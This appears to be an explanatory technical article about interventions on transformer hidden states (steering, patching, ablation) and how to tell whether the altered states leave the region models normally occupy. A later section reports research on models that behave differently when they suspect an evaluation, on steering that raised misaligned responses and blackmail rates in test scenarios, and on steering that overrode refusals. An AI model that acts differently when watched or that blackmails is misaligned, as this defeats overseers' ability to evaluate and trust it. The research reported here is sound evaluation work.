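# Off-manifold activations from steering, patching and ablation in neural networks

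## What are these interventions, and what does it mean for a hidden state to be off the manifold?

A neural network computes its output in layers, and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers for every piece of its input. This vector is called a hidden state or, in many papers, an "activation". Researchers who want to understand or control a network often change a hidden state in the middle of a run and observe the output. They may add a vector to it, replace it with a value from a run on another input, or delete what one part of the network contributed to it. The rest of the computation then starts from a state that the network might never have reached by itself.

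The hidden states that ordinary inputs produce seem to fill only a small part of the available space. Researchers usually picture this part as a thin, often curved region called the activation manifold, and a state outside it is off-manifold. Such a state can make the output incoherent, which matters to anyone steering a model for practical purposes. An experiment that produces such states can also reveal a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use, a problem for anyone interpreting the results. How likely either problem is depends on what "outside" means, and the literature uses the word in several senses.

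### Hidden states and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector it reads. Both add their output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. If h is the state that enters a layer at one token position, the state that leaves it is

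h + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP).

Every later layer reads from this sum, so a change at layer 10 stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Attention heads can also carry its effects to later positions.

### Steering, patching and ablation

Steering adds a fixed direction to the state:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering coefficient. Researchers most often compute v as a difference of means. They run one set of prompts that shows the wanted behaviour and one that does not, average each set's hidden states at a chosen layer and position, and subtract the second average from the first. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists some variants, such as subtracting the states of a single pair of prompts or taking the first principal component of many such differences. v can also be the direction that the decoder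 of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds for one feature. An SAE is a small network that reconstructs hidden states from a few active features.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that changing only which states are averaged made a large difference to steering success in three models. For the question of off-manifold states, though, the size of the added vector matters more. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, observed that a steering vector often needs a norm (length) similar to or greater than that of the hidden state.

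Activation patching takes its new value from a real run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenter runs the model on this prompt (input A), stores the hidden state at some place in the network, and then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" (input B) with the stored state in place of the model's own. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the patched place probably matters for recalling where a landmark is. Whole-state patching copies the entire vector:

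h_B′ = h_A

Subspace patching copies only the part that lies along a chosen direction. With v of length 1, and with p_A = v·h_A and p_B = v·h_B as the projections of the two states onto it, the patched state is

h_B′ = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Algebraically, this is steering with a coefficient that depends on the pair of inputs. The hard part is finding v, or a larger set of directions, which distributed alignment search (DAS) does by optimisation. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) rotate the state into new coordinates, overwrite some of them with the values from input A, and rotate back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the swaps change the output as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. The training objective rewards the right output but does not constrain the patched state to stay near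 natural ones.

Ablation removes the information that a component carries. If c(x) is the component's output on input x, ablation puts some value a in its place, so that the residual stream becomes h − c(x) + a. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the main choices of a:

- zero ablation uses a = 0;
- mean ablation uses the average of c over a dataset;
- resample ablation uses c(x′) for another input x′, which the experimenter draws at random;
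- optimal ablation, their own proposal, uses the constant that keeps the expected loss of the ablated model lowest.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for a hidden state. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts the average activation, from resample ablation, which averages the effects of inserting different activations over many draws. The average activation need not resemble any of the activations used to compute it.

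### Four meanings of "off-manifold"

In the strictest sense, a state is off-manifold if no input produces it. A language model accepts only finitely many prompts up to its maximum length, so the states it can produce at a given layer form a set of isolated points in a continuous space, called the reachable set. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost surely produces a state outside this set. They build on a result by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states. The proof treats the gap between a steered state and a natural one as a real-analytic function of the network's parameters (a function that equals its Taylor series near every point). Unless such a function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of probability zero. The result holds for both random vectors and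 difference-of-means vectors.

This sense doesn't take distance into account. A state that differs from a natural one only in the ninth decimal place is just as unreachable as a vector of random numbers, but there is no reason to expect the later layers to process the two alike.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, instead judge a state against a class of inputs. If an intervention aims to make the network treat its input as a member of class K, they call the altered state divergent when it lies outside the support of class K, roughly the set of states that inputs of that class produce. By this definition, a typical state for Tuesday is off-manifold if the intervention was meant to produce a state for Thursday. Whether a state is off-manifold therefore depends on how finely the classes are divided, so a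 claim that it is has to name the class.

Off-manifold can also be defined by density, as a matter of degree, to mean far from where hidden states usually are. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that, for inputs the model handles stably, the hidden state lies within a distance ε of a low-dimensional set with probability at least 1 − δ. The density and reachability definitions can also disagree in the other direction. A prompt of garbled text produces a state that is reachable by definition, but few other states may lie near it.

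A state can also be judged by how well the later layers can decode it. Xu and colleagues introduce a validity function for this, with values between 0 and 1, and assume that validity never rises as the state moves away from the manifold. But moving away from the manifold need not affect the network's later computation. If the rest of the network receives the state h only through the next weight matrix W, and a change v satisfies W(h + v) = Wh, then h can move any distance along v without affecting what follows. Grant and colleagues generalise this to the behavioural null-space, the changes that leave the output the same for every state in a specified set. Conversely, a network may perform badly on a state that a real but unusual prompt produced.

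### Natural alone, unnatural in context

So far this concerns one vector, but a transformer computes a vector for every position at every layer, and in a natural run these vectors are consistent with each other. Whole-state patching breaks that consistency. The state from the Eiffel Tower run is natural, since a real prompt produced it, but the earlier positions still contain information about the Colosseum, and attention heads in later layers can read both. Li and Janson use "spoofing" for the information that a replacement value inserts. This information may lead the network to treat the input as some other input, or it may conflict with the information in the untouched components, so that the network treats the input in a way it never treated any training input.

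Careful prompt design reduces the conflict. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) favours pairs of prompts that differ in a few tokens, because both prompts are ordinary text and so give in-distribution states. The copied state is then in-distribution, but the states around it in the patched run may not be. Similarly, Mishra and colleagues prove that even if a steering vector is tailored to hit one natural state exactly, the steered run almost surely departs from the natural run at the next token.

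### Seven weekdays on a circle

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and the network represents weekdays as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Monday is at (1, 0), and each following day is 51.4° further around the circle. Suppose also that small variations between prompts produce states everywhere between these points, so the whole circle counts as natural. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found the weekdays in order around a similar loop in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B.

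The point opposite Monday is (−1, 0), halfway between Thursday and Friday. Steering from Monday towards it uses v = (−2, 0), and with α = 0.5 the state lands on (0, 0), the centre of the circle. Subspace patching along the first coordinate, from the circle point (0, 1) into Monday, also gives the centre, (1, 0) + (0 − 1)(1, 0) = (0, 0), which is a mixture of two natural states that resembles neither. If a single component writes the whole circle, mean ablation of that component also gives the centre, because the seven weekdays average to (0, 0).

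The centre is at distance 1 from every natural state. No prompt in the example produces it, and it is outside the support of the weekday states, where their density is zero. But it is inside their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of natural states. Grant and colleagues suggest projecting onto the convex hull of a class as a safeguard. If the class is "Thursday", the hull is a small patch near Thursday and projection would move the centre to that patch, but if the class is "weekday", projection would leave the centre where it is.

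We can't tell from the geometry alone whether the later layers handle the centre badly. If they score each day by the dot product of the state with that day's direction, all seven scores are 0 and each day gets a probability of 1/7, which no weekday prompt would produce. If they don't use these two coordinates, moving the state to the centre doesn't change the output.

### What the usual measures compute, and what they miss

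The table gives six common measures for this example. The last two compare sets of states, so for those the altered set is seven copies of the centre.

| Measure | What it computes | Natural weekday | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector norm | Length of the state | 1 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the mean, in units of the spread in each direction | 1.41 | 0 |
| PCA residual | Distance from the flat subspace that holds most of the variance | 0 | 0 |
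| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the closest other natural state | 0.87 | 1 |
| Earth mover's distance | Least average distance needed to move one set onto the other | 0 | 1 |
| Fréchet distance | Gap between Gaussians fitted to the two sets | 0 | 1 |

The centre of the weekday circle has an unusual norm only because the circle surrounds the origin. If every state, including the centre, also had a third coordinate of 10, the natural states would have a norm of 10.05 and the centre a norm of 10, a difference of half a per cent. A typical norm is also weak evidence that a state is on the manifold, since the state can still point in a direction that no natural state takes.

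The Mahalanobis distance of a state h from the mean μ is √((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)), where Σ is the covariance matrix. On the circle the variance is ½ in each direction, so every weekday scores √2 and the centre scores 0, the best possible. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses this type of test after reducing the dimension with principal component analysis (PCA), with the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the natural distances. Here the cut-off would be 1.41, so the centre would pass, while a state at 1.2 times Monday, only 0.2 from the circle, would score 1.70 and fail. The method fits separate distributions for prompts with and without the target behaviour. This may be quite adequate when the natural states form a compact cloud, but the test is unreliable when they surround a hole.

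A PCA residual also fails to detect that the centre is off the manifold, because the centre lies in the plane of the circle. Grant and colleagues use a local version that does better. They run PCA on the neighbours of a natural state and measure how far the altered state lies from the resulting tangent space. On a densely sampled circle, the tangent space is a line and the centre scores 1. With only seven points, the method can fail. In a neighbourhood of Monday, Tuesday and Sunday, 93% of the variance lies along the tangent, so the rule of keeping enough components to explain 95% retains both dimensions and the residual drops to 0. Another of their measures rebuilds the altered state as a weighted sum of its natural neighbours, with weights that add up to 1. It also misses the centre, because any three days of the week can rebuild it exactly.

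Nearest-neighbour distance comes closest to the intuitive notion, and it identifies the centre as off-manifold whenever the sample is dense, but it works poorly in high dimensions. Suppose each state also carries independent noise with standard deviation 0.05 in each of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama's 8-billion-parameter model. Two natural Monday states are then about 4.53 apart. A Monday state steered to the centre, keeping its noise, is about 4.63 from any natural state outside its own run. Steering moved the state by 1, but this increased the distance by only about 0.1.

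Density estimates involve a further choice. A kernel estimate puts a Gaussian bump on every natural state and adds the bumps up, so the result depends on their width. For the seven weekdays, the density at the centre is about 1/38 of the density at Monday with bumps of width 0.3, but 30% higher than at Monday with bumps of width 1.

Measures on whole sets catch some of these failures and add others. The earth mover's distance in the table is 1 because every altered state sits at distance 1 from the circle, but it is an average: if one altered state in a hundred lands on the centre and the rest are natural, it falls to about 0.01. The Fréchet distance uses only means and covariances, and its square is

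‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Seven copies of the centre have the right mean but no variance, so their Fréchet distance is 1. Suppose instead that half of the altered states are at the centre and the other half are spread evenly round a circle of radius √2. Their mean and covariance match the natural ones exactly, so the Fréchet distance is 0, although none of them lies on the natural circle. The earth mover's distance for the same set is 0.71.

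Neither distance can detect that a state is in the wrong context. If there are equal numbers of Monday and Thursday prompts and an intervention swaps their states, the set of states stays the same, so both distances are 0. To detect the mismatch, a measure would have to cover several positions or layers jointly. Luo and colleagues, for instance, model each token's state separately, so their Fréchet distances don't account for context.

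### Why a baseline is needed

In the nearest-neighbour row of the table, the centre scores 1, only slightly more than a genuine weekday, which scores 0.87 because its neighbours on the circle are that far away. None of these numbers means much without the score that natural states get when compared with other natural states.

For distances between sets of states, the baseline also includes sampling error, because two finite samples from the same distribution differ. Luo and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance between natural states from their training data and natural states from held-out data, with 50,000 states in a sample. It was 0.22 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 2.60 for an 8-billion-parameter one. A distance of 2 would be about nine times the baseline in the smaller model but below the baseline in the larger one.

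The natural states in the baseline must also be appropriate to the intervention. If an intervention turned every input into a perfect Thursday, the earth mover's distance from the resulting states to the full set of seven weekdays would be 1.25, because most of the week is far from Thursday. Seven copies of the centre would score only 1, so the flawless intervention would look worse than the broken one. Grant and colleagues compute their baseline from the natural states that the altered ones ought to approximate, so a difference in the mix of classes affects both distances. In this example it is safer still to compare the altered states with natural Thursdays alone, because the flawless states then score 0 and the centre scores 1.

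## Do common interventions leave the region a model normally occupies?

Patching can produce an unnatural state even when it combines two typical ones. Grant and colleagues prove this for coordinate patching, which copies some coordinates of one hidden state into another. Suppose the natural states of a class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two of them, c + u and c + v, and build a new state from the first coordinate of c + u and the second coordinate of c + v. Its offset from the centre is (u₁, v₂), so its distance from the centre is

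√(u₁² + v₂²)

If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both original states are on the edge of the disc, but the patched state is √2 r from the center, about 41% farther out than the edge.

When two states are picked uniformly at random from the disc, the patched state lands outside it only about 9.5% of the time. A thin region is much easier to leave. On the weekday circle from the previous section, 36 of the 42 ways to combine one day's first coordinate with a different day's second coordinate give a state off the circle.

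Grant and colleagues also work out which regions coordinate patching can never leave. Such a region must contain every combination of the values that its coordinates take in natural states, because patching can build any combination one coordinate at a time. One can start from a natural state that has the first value and copy in each remaining value from a natural state that has it, and every step stays inside the region. If the region is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. The main text extends this claim to all shapes, but the proof needs convexity. For example, the four points (±1, ±1) include every combination of their coordinate values but don't form a box.

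Patching keeps a state within the region a model normally occupies when the patched part varies independently of the rest. The same applies to distributed alignment search (DAS), which swaps coordinates after a rotation. A swap is guaranteed to stay inside the region only if every natural value of the chosen subspace also occurs with every natural value of everything else. A language model's hidden states probably don't meet this condition exactly. But the theorem doesn't bound how far outside the region a swap can land, and the distance can be small. In a ball with 4,096 dimensions, swapping half the coordinates of two random points leaves the ball almost half the time, typically by less than 1% of the radius.

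### Measurements on language models

To see what happens in real models, Grant and colleagues measured three common interventions.

| Intervention | Model and layer | Sample | Natural states that the altered ones should match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama 3 8B Instruct, average over all layers | 100 contexts, 4 token positions | States where the swapped item occurs naturally |
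| SAE reconstruction | Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 states | The states that went into the SAE |
| Boundless DAS | A Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters | 1,000 states | States with the variable values that the swap should produce |

The mean-difference test repeats an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt on how models link entities to their attributes. Boundless DAS is a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. In all three cases, the earth mover's distance between altered and natural states was larger than the baseline distance between two sets of natural states. Grant and colleagues show the distances only as bars in a chart, without values, so the result is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size. They also stress that a gap doesn't make a method invalid, since some divergence doesn't undermine an experiment's conclusion.

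The results for mean-difference patching give some reason not to rely on a single measure. Layer 10 had the lowest earth mover's distance of any layer, but across layers the distance did not always agree with how separate the natural and altered states looked in a plot. The plots are also biased toward showing separation, because they use the top two principal components of both sets together, and a gap between the sets adds variance that these components tend to capture.

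The SAE result is perhaps the most surprising to readers who associate off-manifold states with strong steering, because the experimenters did not try to change the model's behaviour. They only passed the states through the autoencoder and back, which loses whatever the active features don't capture. Other interventions go much further. Grant and colleagues note that some patching experiments multiply feature values by up to 15.

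High accuracy doesn't rule out divergence either. In a small synthetic task with ten classes, DAS trained on outputs alone achieved the intended swap 99.7% of the time, but the earth mover's distance between patched and natural states was 0.032 along the two dimensions that carried the classes. With an objective that pulls patched states towards natural ones, the distance fell to 0.007, while accuracy was almost unchanged at 99.9%.

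### Why no prompt reproduces a steered state exactly

To prove that steering almost surely leaves the reachable set, Mishra and colleagues rule out a match for one pair of prompts at a time. Fix a prompt s to steer and a candidate prompt s′ that might reproduce the steered state. Write Θ for the network's parameters and define

g(Θ, v) = ‖h(s′) − (h(s) + v)‖²

This is zero exactly when the candidate succeeds. If the MLP layers use a smooth function such as GELU, g is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only with probability zero. The argument doesn't cover networks with ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Finding one choice of Θ and v with g > 0 therefore shows that the candidate succeeds with probability zero for this pair of prompts. Since there are countably many pairs, and countably many probabilities of zero add up to zero, the probability that it succeeds for any pair is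 also zero.

For a random steering vector, v = 0 provides the required example. In that case, g measures the gap between two unsteered states, which Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown isn't zero everywhere. They had also shown that a finite number of training steps preserves the property, so the result extends from random networks to trained ones.

A difference-of-means vector is harder to handle because it comes from the network itself. Changing Θ changes both the states and the vector, so one can't just set v to zero. Mishra and colleagues instead construct example networks by hand. If the two states are at different positions, the network outputs only the position. If they are at the same position but the tokens there differ, it outputs only the token. If the tokens also match, a single attention head copies information from the first place where the prompts differ.

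These constructions assume that the contrasting prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat prompts usually break the second assumption because they open with the same special token and end with the same template. The constructions as written don't cover such prompts, but the result probably still holds. For example, if every prompt in both sets ends with the same token, the network that outputs only the token gives a steering vector of zero, and g is still positive.

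In the last case, an adversary picks v = h(s′) − h(s), so the steered state equals a natural one. But steering adds the same vector at the next position, where the difference between the two runs would have to equal v again. Mishra and colleagues show that this too has probability zero. To match a natural run for longer, an experimenter would need a different vector at each position, which amounts to patching in the other run.

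### What the theorem leaves open

The reachable set has measure zero, so the proof holds however small the random steering vector is. The theorem therefore can't explain why one steering vector is harmless and another turns the output into gibberish. By the same standard, most remedies that produce a state close to the natural ones would also fail, unless that state is itself reachable.

It is more useful to ask how close a steered state comes to some natural state, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. Counting prompts doesn't answer this question. Llama 3.2 1B, one of their test models, has hidden states with 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Covering a ball in that space takes at least 2^2048 balls of half its radius, or about 10^616, and there are more possible 121-token prompts than that. The hidden states these prompts produce could in principle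 come close to every point of the ball, or they could all lie in a thin part of it.

The theorem also treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. Mishra and colleagues say their proof doesn't cover quantised models, which store numbers at even lower precision, though a 4-bit version of Llama gave similar results in their experiments.

### Searching for a matching prompt

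Mishra and colleagues ran those experiments on three small chat models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They steered each model with one vector related to refusal and one for a malicious persona, using ten prompts per vector. They then tried to recover a prompt from the steered states with SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose hidden state matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural states in all three models, but failed at the first token every time when given steered states.

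A failure at the first token is only limited evidence that no prompt produces the steered state. The state at that position depends on a single token, so the search has compared the steered state with just one candidate per vocabulary entry. It has not reached the longer contexts in which most natural states arise. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original.

In a variant of the test, the researchers made the algorithm accept the nearest token at each position. It usually rebuilt the original prompt exactly, and the rebuilt prompt gave ordinary, unsteered output. Even large steering coefficients didn't bring the states closer to other tokens. So among the candidates, the natural state nearest to a steered state was usually the one it had started from. If steering acts at a single layer, it moves every prompt state at that layer by exactly |α|‖v‖, a distance the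 experimenter chooses.

Mishra and colleagues tested longer prompts by putting between 1 and 64 worked examples of the steered behaviour before the test query. They compared the unsteered model's states on these prompts, at the query and the response, with the steered model's states on the same text without examples. In Llama 3.2 1B, the distance between the two grew as they added examples, even though 32 or 64 examples shifted the behaviour in the same direction as steering. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering produce similar behaviour by different means.

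A larger distance to the steered state does not show that adding examples to the prompt failed to move the natural state along the steering vector v. Suppose steering adds αv to the natural state and the examples add αv + w, with w at right angles to v. The distance to the steered state is then ‖w‖ with the examples and |α|‖v‖ without them, so it grows whenever w is larger than αv, even though the examples moved the state along v exactly as far as steering did. A large w is quite plausible, because sixty-four examples change the topic, the position of every token and much else. Measuring the movement along v separately would help, as would a comparison with an equally long prefix of unrelated examples.

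In another test from the same paper, Llama 3.2 1B was told to copy a steered response that was in its prompt. It repeated the response word for word, but its hidden states still didn't match the steered ones. A model can therefore produce the same text from different states, so the fact that no prompt produces a given state doesn't imply that no prompt produces the corresponding behaviour.

Steering may produce a behaviour that a prompt cannot, so prompts have to be tested separately. In most of the seven models in one comparison, a simple text-only method overrode refusals almost as often as steering did. In a model with additional safety training, steering worked in 91% of cases and the text method never worked, though other prompts might have done better.

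### Steering as a change of belief

A more optimistic view of the link between steering and prompting comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat both as ways to change a model's belief in a concept, such as a persona, where belief means the probability p that the model's answers imply. With steering coefficient α and N examples in the prompt, their formula is

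log(p / (1 − p)) = aα + b + γN^k

Here b is the starting log odds, a and γ set the strength of the two influences, and k is below 1 because each example adds less evidence than the one before. The steering term relies on the assumption that the network represents the concept along a direction. If so, adding a given multiple of that direction shifts the log odds by the same amount for every prompt, like a change in a Bayesian prior.

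Suppose that b = −6, γ = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach even odds. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 16 examples, and steering that adds 4 reduces it to 4 examples. A small change in the steering or in the number of examples can therefore change the behaviour quite suddenly.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 examples and five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each set about a different persona. For steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98. The predicted number of examples at which the persona takes over correlated at 0.97 with the observed number. These correlations are high for a formula with four fitted parameters, but the formula describes averages over many questions, and the left-out strengths came from the same range as those used in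 the fit.

Mishra and colleagues call this a useful abstraction but argue that their own results show a disconnect inside the model. The two papers are compatible. The answer to a yes-or-no question depends on the difference between the scores of "yes" and "no", and a state with thousands of dimensions can change in many ways without altering that difference. Two states can therefore be far apart and still express the same belief in Bigelow and colleagues' sense. Bigelow and colleagues' fit also doesn't show that steering and examples share a mechanism, because any two influences that add up in the log odds would satisfy the formula.

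Some of Bigelow and colleagues' findings limit the analogy. Contrary to their expectation, steering vectors computed from prompts with several examples were weaker than those from a single query, after rescaling to equal length. Steering had no clear effect in one other model, Phi-4-mini. The formula holds only for moderate coefficients, up to 3 in either direction for three of the personas and 1.5 for the other two. The researchers say that unlimited steering would push states outside the region where the model's beliefs are defined. Within the range they tested, steering seems to predict how a model's average answers respond to prompts.

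### Steering against evaluation awareness

AI developers use steering to find out whether the unsteered model would behave worse if it couldn't tell that it was in a test. This question is becoming more pressing. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far.

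*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They steered along SAE features related to evaluations, and along differences between prompts that presented a scenario as fictional and prompts that presented it as real. The model then mentioned evaluations less often and sometimes gave more misaligned responses. Mishra and colleagues cite a misalignment rate of 8% with one steering vector, compared with nearly zero in the standard tests.

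The reported effects of steering on later models are modest. According to Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model), quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, steering increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts but had limited effects on other evaluations. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model's misalignment rates even with steering stayed below those of the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

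Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus result, and the increase in misaligned behaviour is consistent with both. The model may be more willing to take part in misuse in real deployment than the tests suggest. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. It would then have the same suspicion in deployment, and steering would remove a safeguard that real users would still face.

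A third possibility is that the displacement itself changes the behaviour, whatever the vector is supposed to represent. Control vectors are meant to rule this out, with mixed results. According to Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on the open-weight model GLM-5. One control vector, derived from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the rate of blackmail in a test scenario about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led the model to say it was in an evaluation and not to blackmail. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, but wants more work before anyone relies on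 them.

Random directions have looked more neutral in some experiments. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* builds a vector from 270 pairs of prompts that contrast an automated grader with a human one. In a reader's replication, this vector lowered the model's agreeableness score from 77 to 62 and raised its power-seeking score from 19 to 33. A random Gaussian vector gave scores of 78 and 24, and moved none of the six reported traits by more than 5 points. However, the replication tested only one random vector, and a vector for only the grading criterion moved no trait by more than 7 points, which is hard to distinguish from the random vector's effect.

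Steering in a random direction can also change a model's output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model's stories towards or away from social events. At one strength, a random direction lowered the rate of these events by 6.58 percentage points. Steering towards them raised their rate by 23.70 points relative to the random control, but by only about 17 points relative to no steering.

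One likely reason that sentences about a bookshelf have more effect than random noise is that a random vector has only a small component along any particular direction the later layers use. In 4,096 dimensions, its typical cosine with a given direction is only about 0.016. The difference between two real sentences lies along directions in which natural states vary, and later layers are more likely to respond to those. A random vector of equal length is therefore a weak control. Beating it shows that the effect isn't a result of distance alone, but not that the effect comes from the labeled concept.

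A control built from the same data can have the opposite problem, making a specific vector look unspecific because the control still contains part of the target direction. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines how much of that direction remains when the control is built in the same way as the vector but with randomised signs. Suppose every pair of prompts gives the same difference d. Averaging these differences with random signs gives a multiple of d, and rescaling it to the original length gives d or −d, unless the signs cancel exactly. In less extreme cases some of the target direction also survives, and adding more pairs doesn't remove it, because the shared part and the noise shrink at the same rate.

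A fair control vector must get the same search over settings as the steering vector. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model with a behavioural marker that appears on 98.1% of benchmark questions and 4.4% of ordinary chats. For each direction and sign, the researchers tried eleven groups of layers at three strengths and kept the setting that changed the marker most while accuracy stayed within 5 points of the unsteered model's. With 33 settings to try, even an irrelevant vector has a fair chance of having some effect in at least one of them.

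This kind of steering is better tested on a model whose behaviour in deployment is already known, because researchers can check the steered behaviour against it. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to use Python type hints during evaluation but not during deployment. A steering vector then made it act during evaluation as if it were deployed. Developers of a new model don't already know how it will behave in deployment, and its evaluation awareness may work differently from awareness that researchers trained into a model.

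Researchers can compare hidden states. If steering makes a model process a test as it would process real use, the steered states should move towards the natural states from real conversations with similar requests. Researchers could check this by comparing the distance between steered and natural states with the distance between two natural samples. This would make it easier to distinguish a bookshelf vector that changed the behaviour without bringing the states any closer from one that worked as intended.

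## What happens to the output as a hidden state is pushed further?

An altered hidden state can differ from every natural one and still produce ordinary output. Small changes to the state often affect the output very little. Larger ones can switch it abruptly to a different but sensible answer, and very large ones usually ruin it. The distances at which these effects appear depend heavily on the direction of the change.

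### Plateaus around natural states

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 small on ten-token pieces of web text. Between the first and second layers, they rotated the last token's hidden state towards a random direction, keeping its length constant. They measured the change in the next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. The output barely changed over a wide plateau, up to a rotation of about 40°, which moves the state by 68% of its length.

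The plateau depends on where the state starts. Heimersheim and Mendel repeated the test from synthetic states, which they drew from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of natural states. From there, the same kind of rotation changed the output immediately.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two natural states instead. They took the last token's states A and B after the first layer of two runs, and inserted

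A + t(B − A)

into the run on the first prompt, at 50 values of t from 0 to 1. The models were Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. When one prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the other ended in "in" instead of "very", the final state stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped, and then settled near that of the second. Two prompts about a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust" gave almost a straight line.

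Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy different "stable regions" and that similar prompts probably share one. The straight line is weak evidence for the second claim because they divide every curve by its value at t = 1, which hides how much the output changed overall.

Models seem to learn the plateaus. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became sharper with training and model size, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. The regions are also large. Between two dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last MLP changed sign, but the output appeared to cross only one boundary.

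Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026) have since found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B and five other models, so the exception doesn't seem to apply to the whole Gemma family.

These results are fairly reassuring about off-manifold states. The network's output at a point between two unrelated natural states is close to what one of them would give, except near the boundary. This holds even though a point halfway between them, like the centre of the weekday circle, probably resembles neither.

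### How later layers flatten small changes

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, investigated what causes the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus built up gradually, becoming flatter as more layers separated the change from the measurement. They then froze parts of the network by fixing each one's output at its average over all the interpolation steps. Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely, but freezing the attention blocks had little effect.

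Each MLP responds weakly to changes near the two natural states and more strongly near the boundary between them. These effects roughly multiply across layers, so if each of 20 layers shrank the difference between two nearby states by 10%, about 12% of it would remain.

Plateaus also persisted in a version of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, the operation that rescales a state before each block processes it. That model started with LayerNorm and was fine-tuned to work without it, so the test doesn't rule out that LayerNorm contributes to plateaus in ordinary models.

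Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, argue that later layers actively pull altered states back towards natural ones. They compared natural states with Gaussian states of the same mean and covariance in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. A Fréchet distance can't tell two such sets apart, but the models' own layers did. Natural states grew moderately in length as they passed through a block of layers, while the synthetic ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer of each model, growth alone separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997. (This is the probability that a random natural state scores higher than a random synthetic one.)

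After more layers, the synthetic states began to grow at nearly the natural rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because two states can grow at the same rate without being close to each other.

A reader commenting on Heimersheim and Mendel's report offered a less specific explanation, arguing that plateaus should exist in any model that performs well. Many slightly different prompts call for the same answer, so a good model can't be very sensitive to small variations. Heimersheim replied that this explains why a model should be insensitive but not how it achieves this. Under both explanations, small departures from natural states should usually do little harm.

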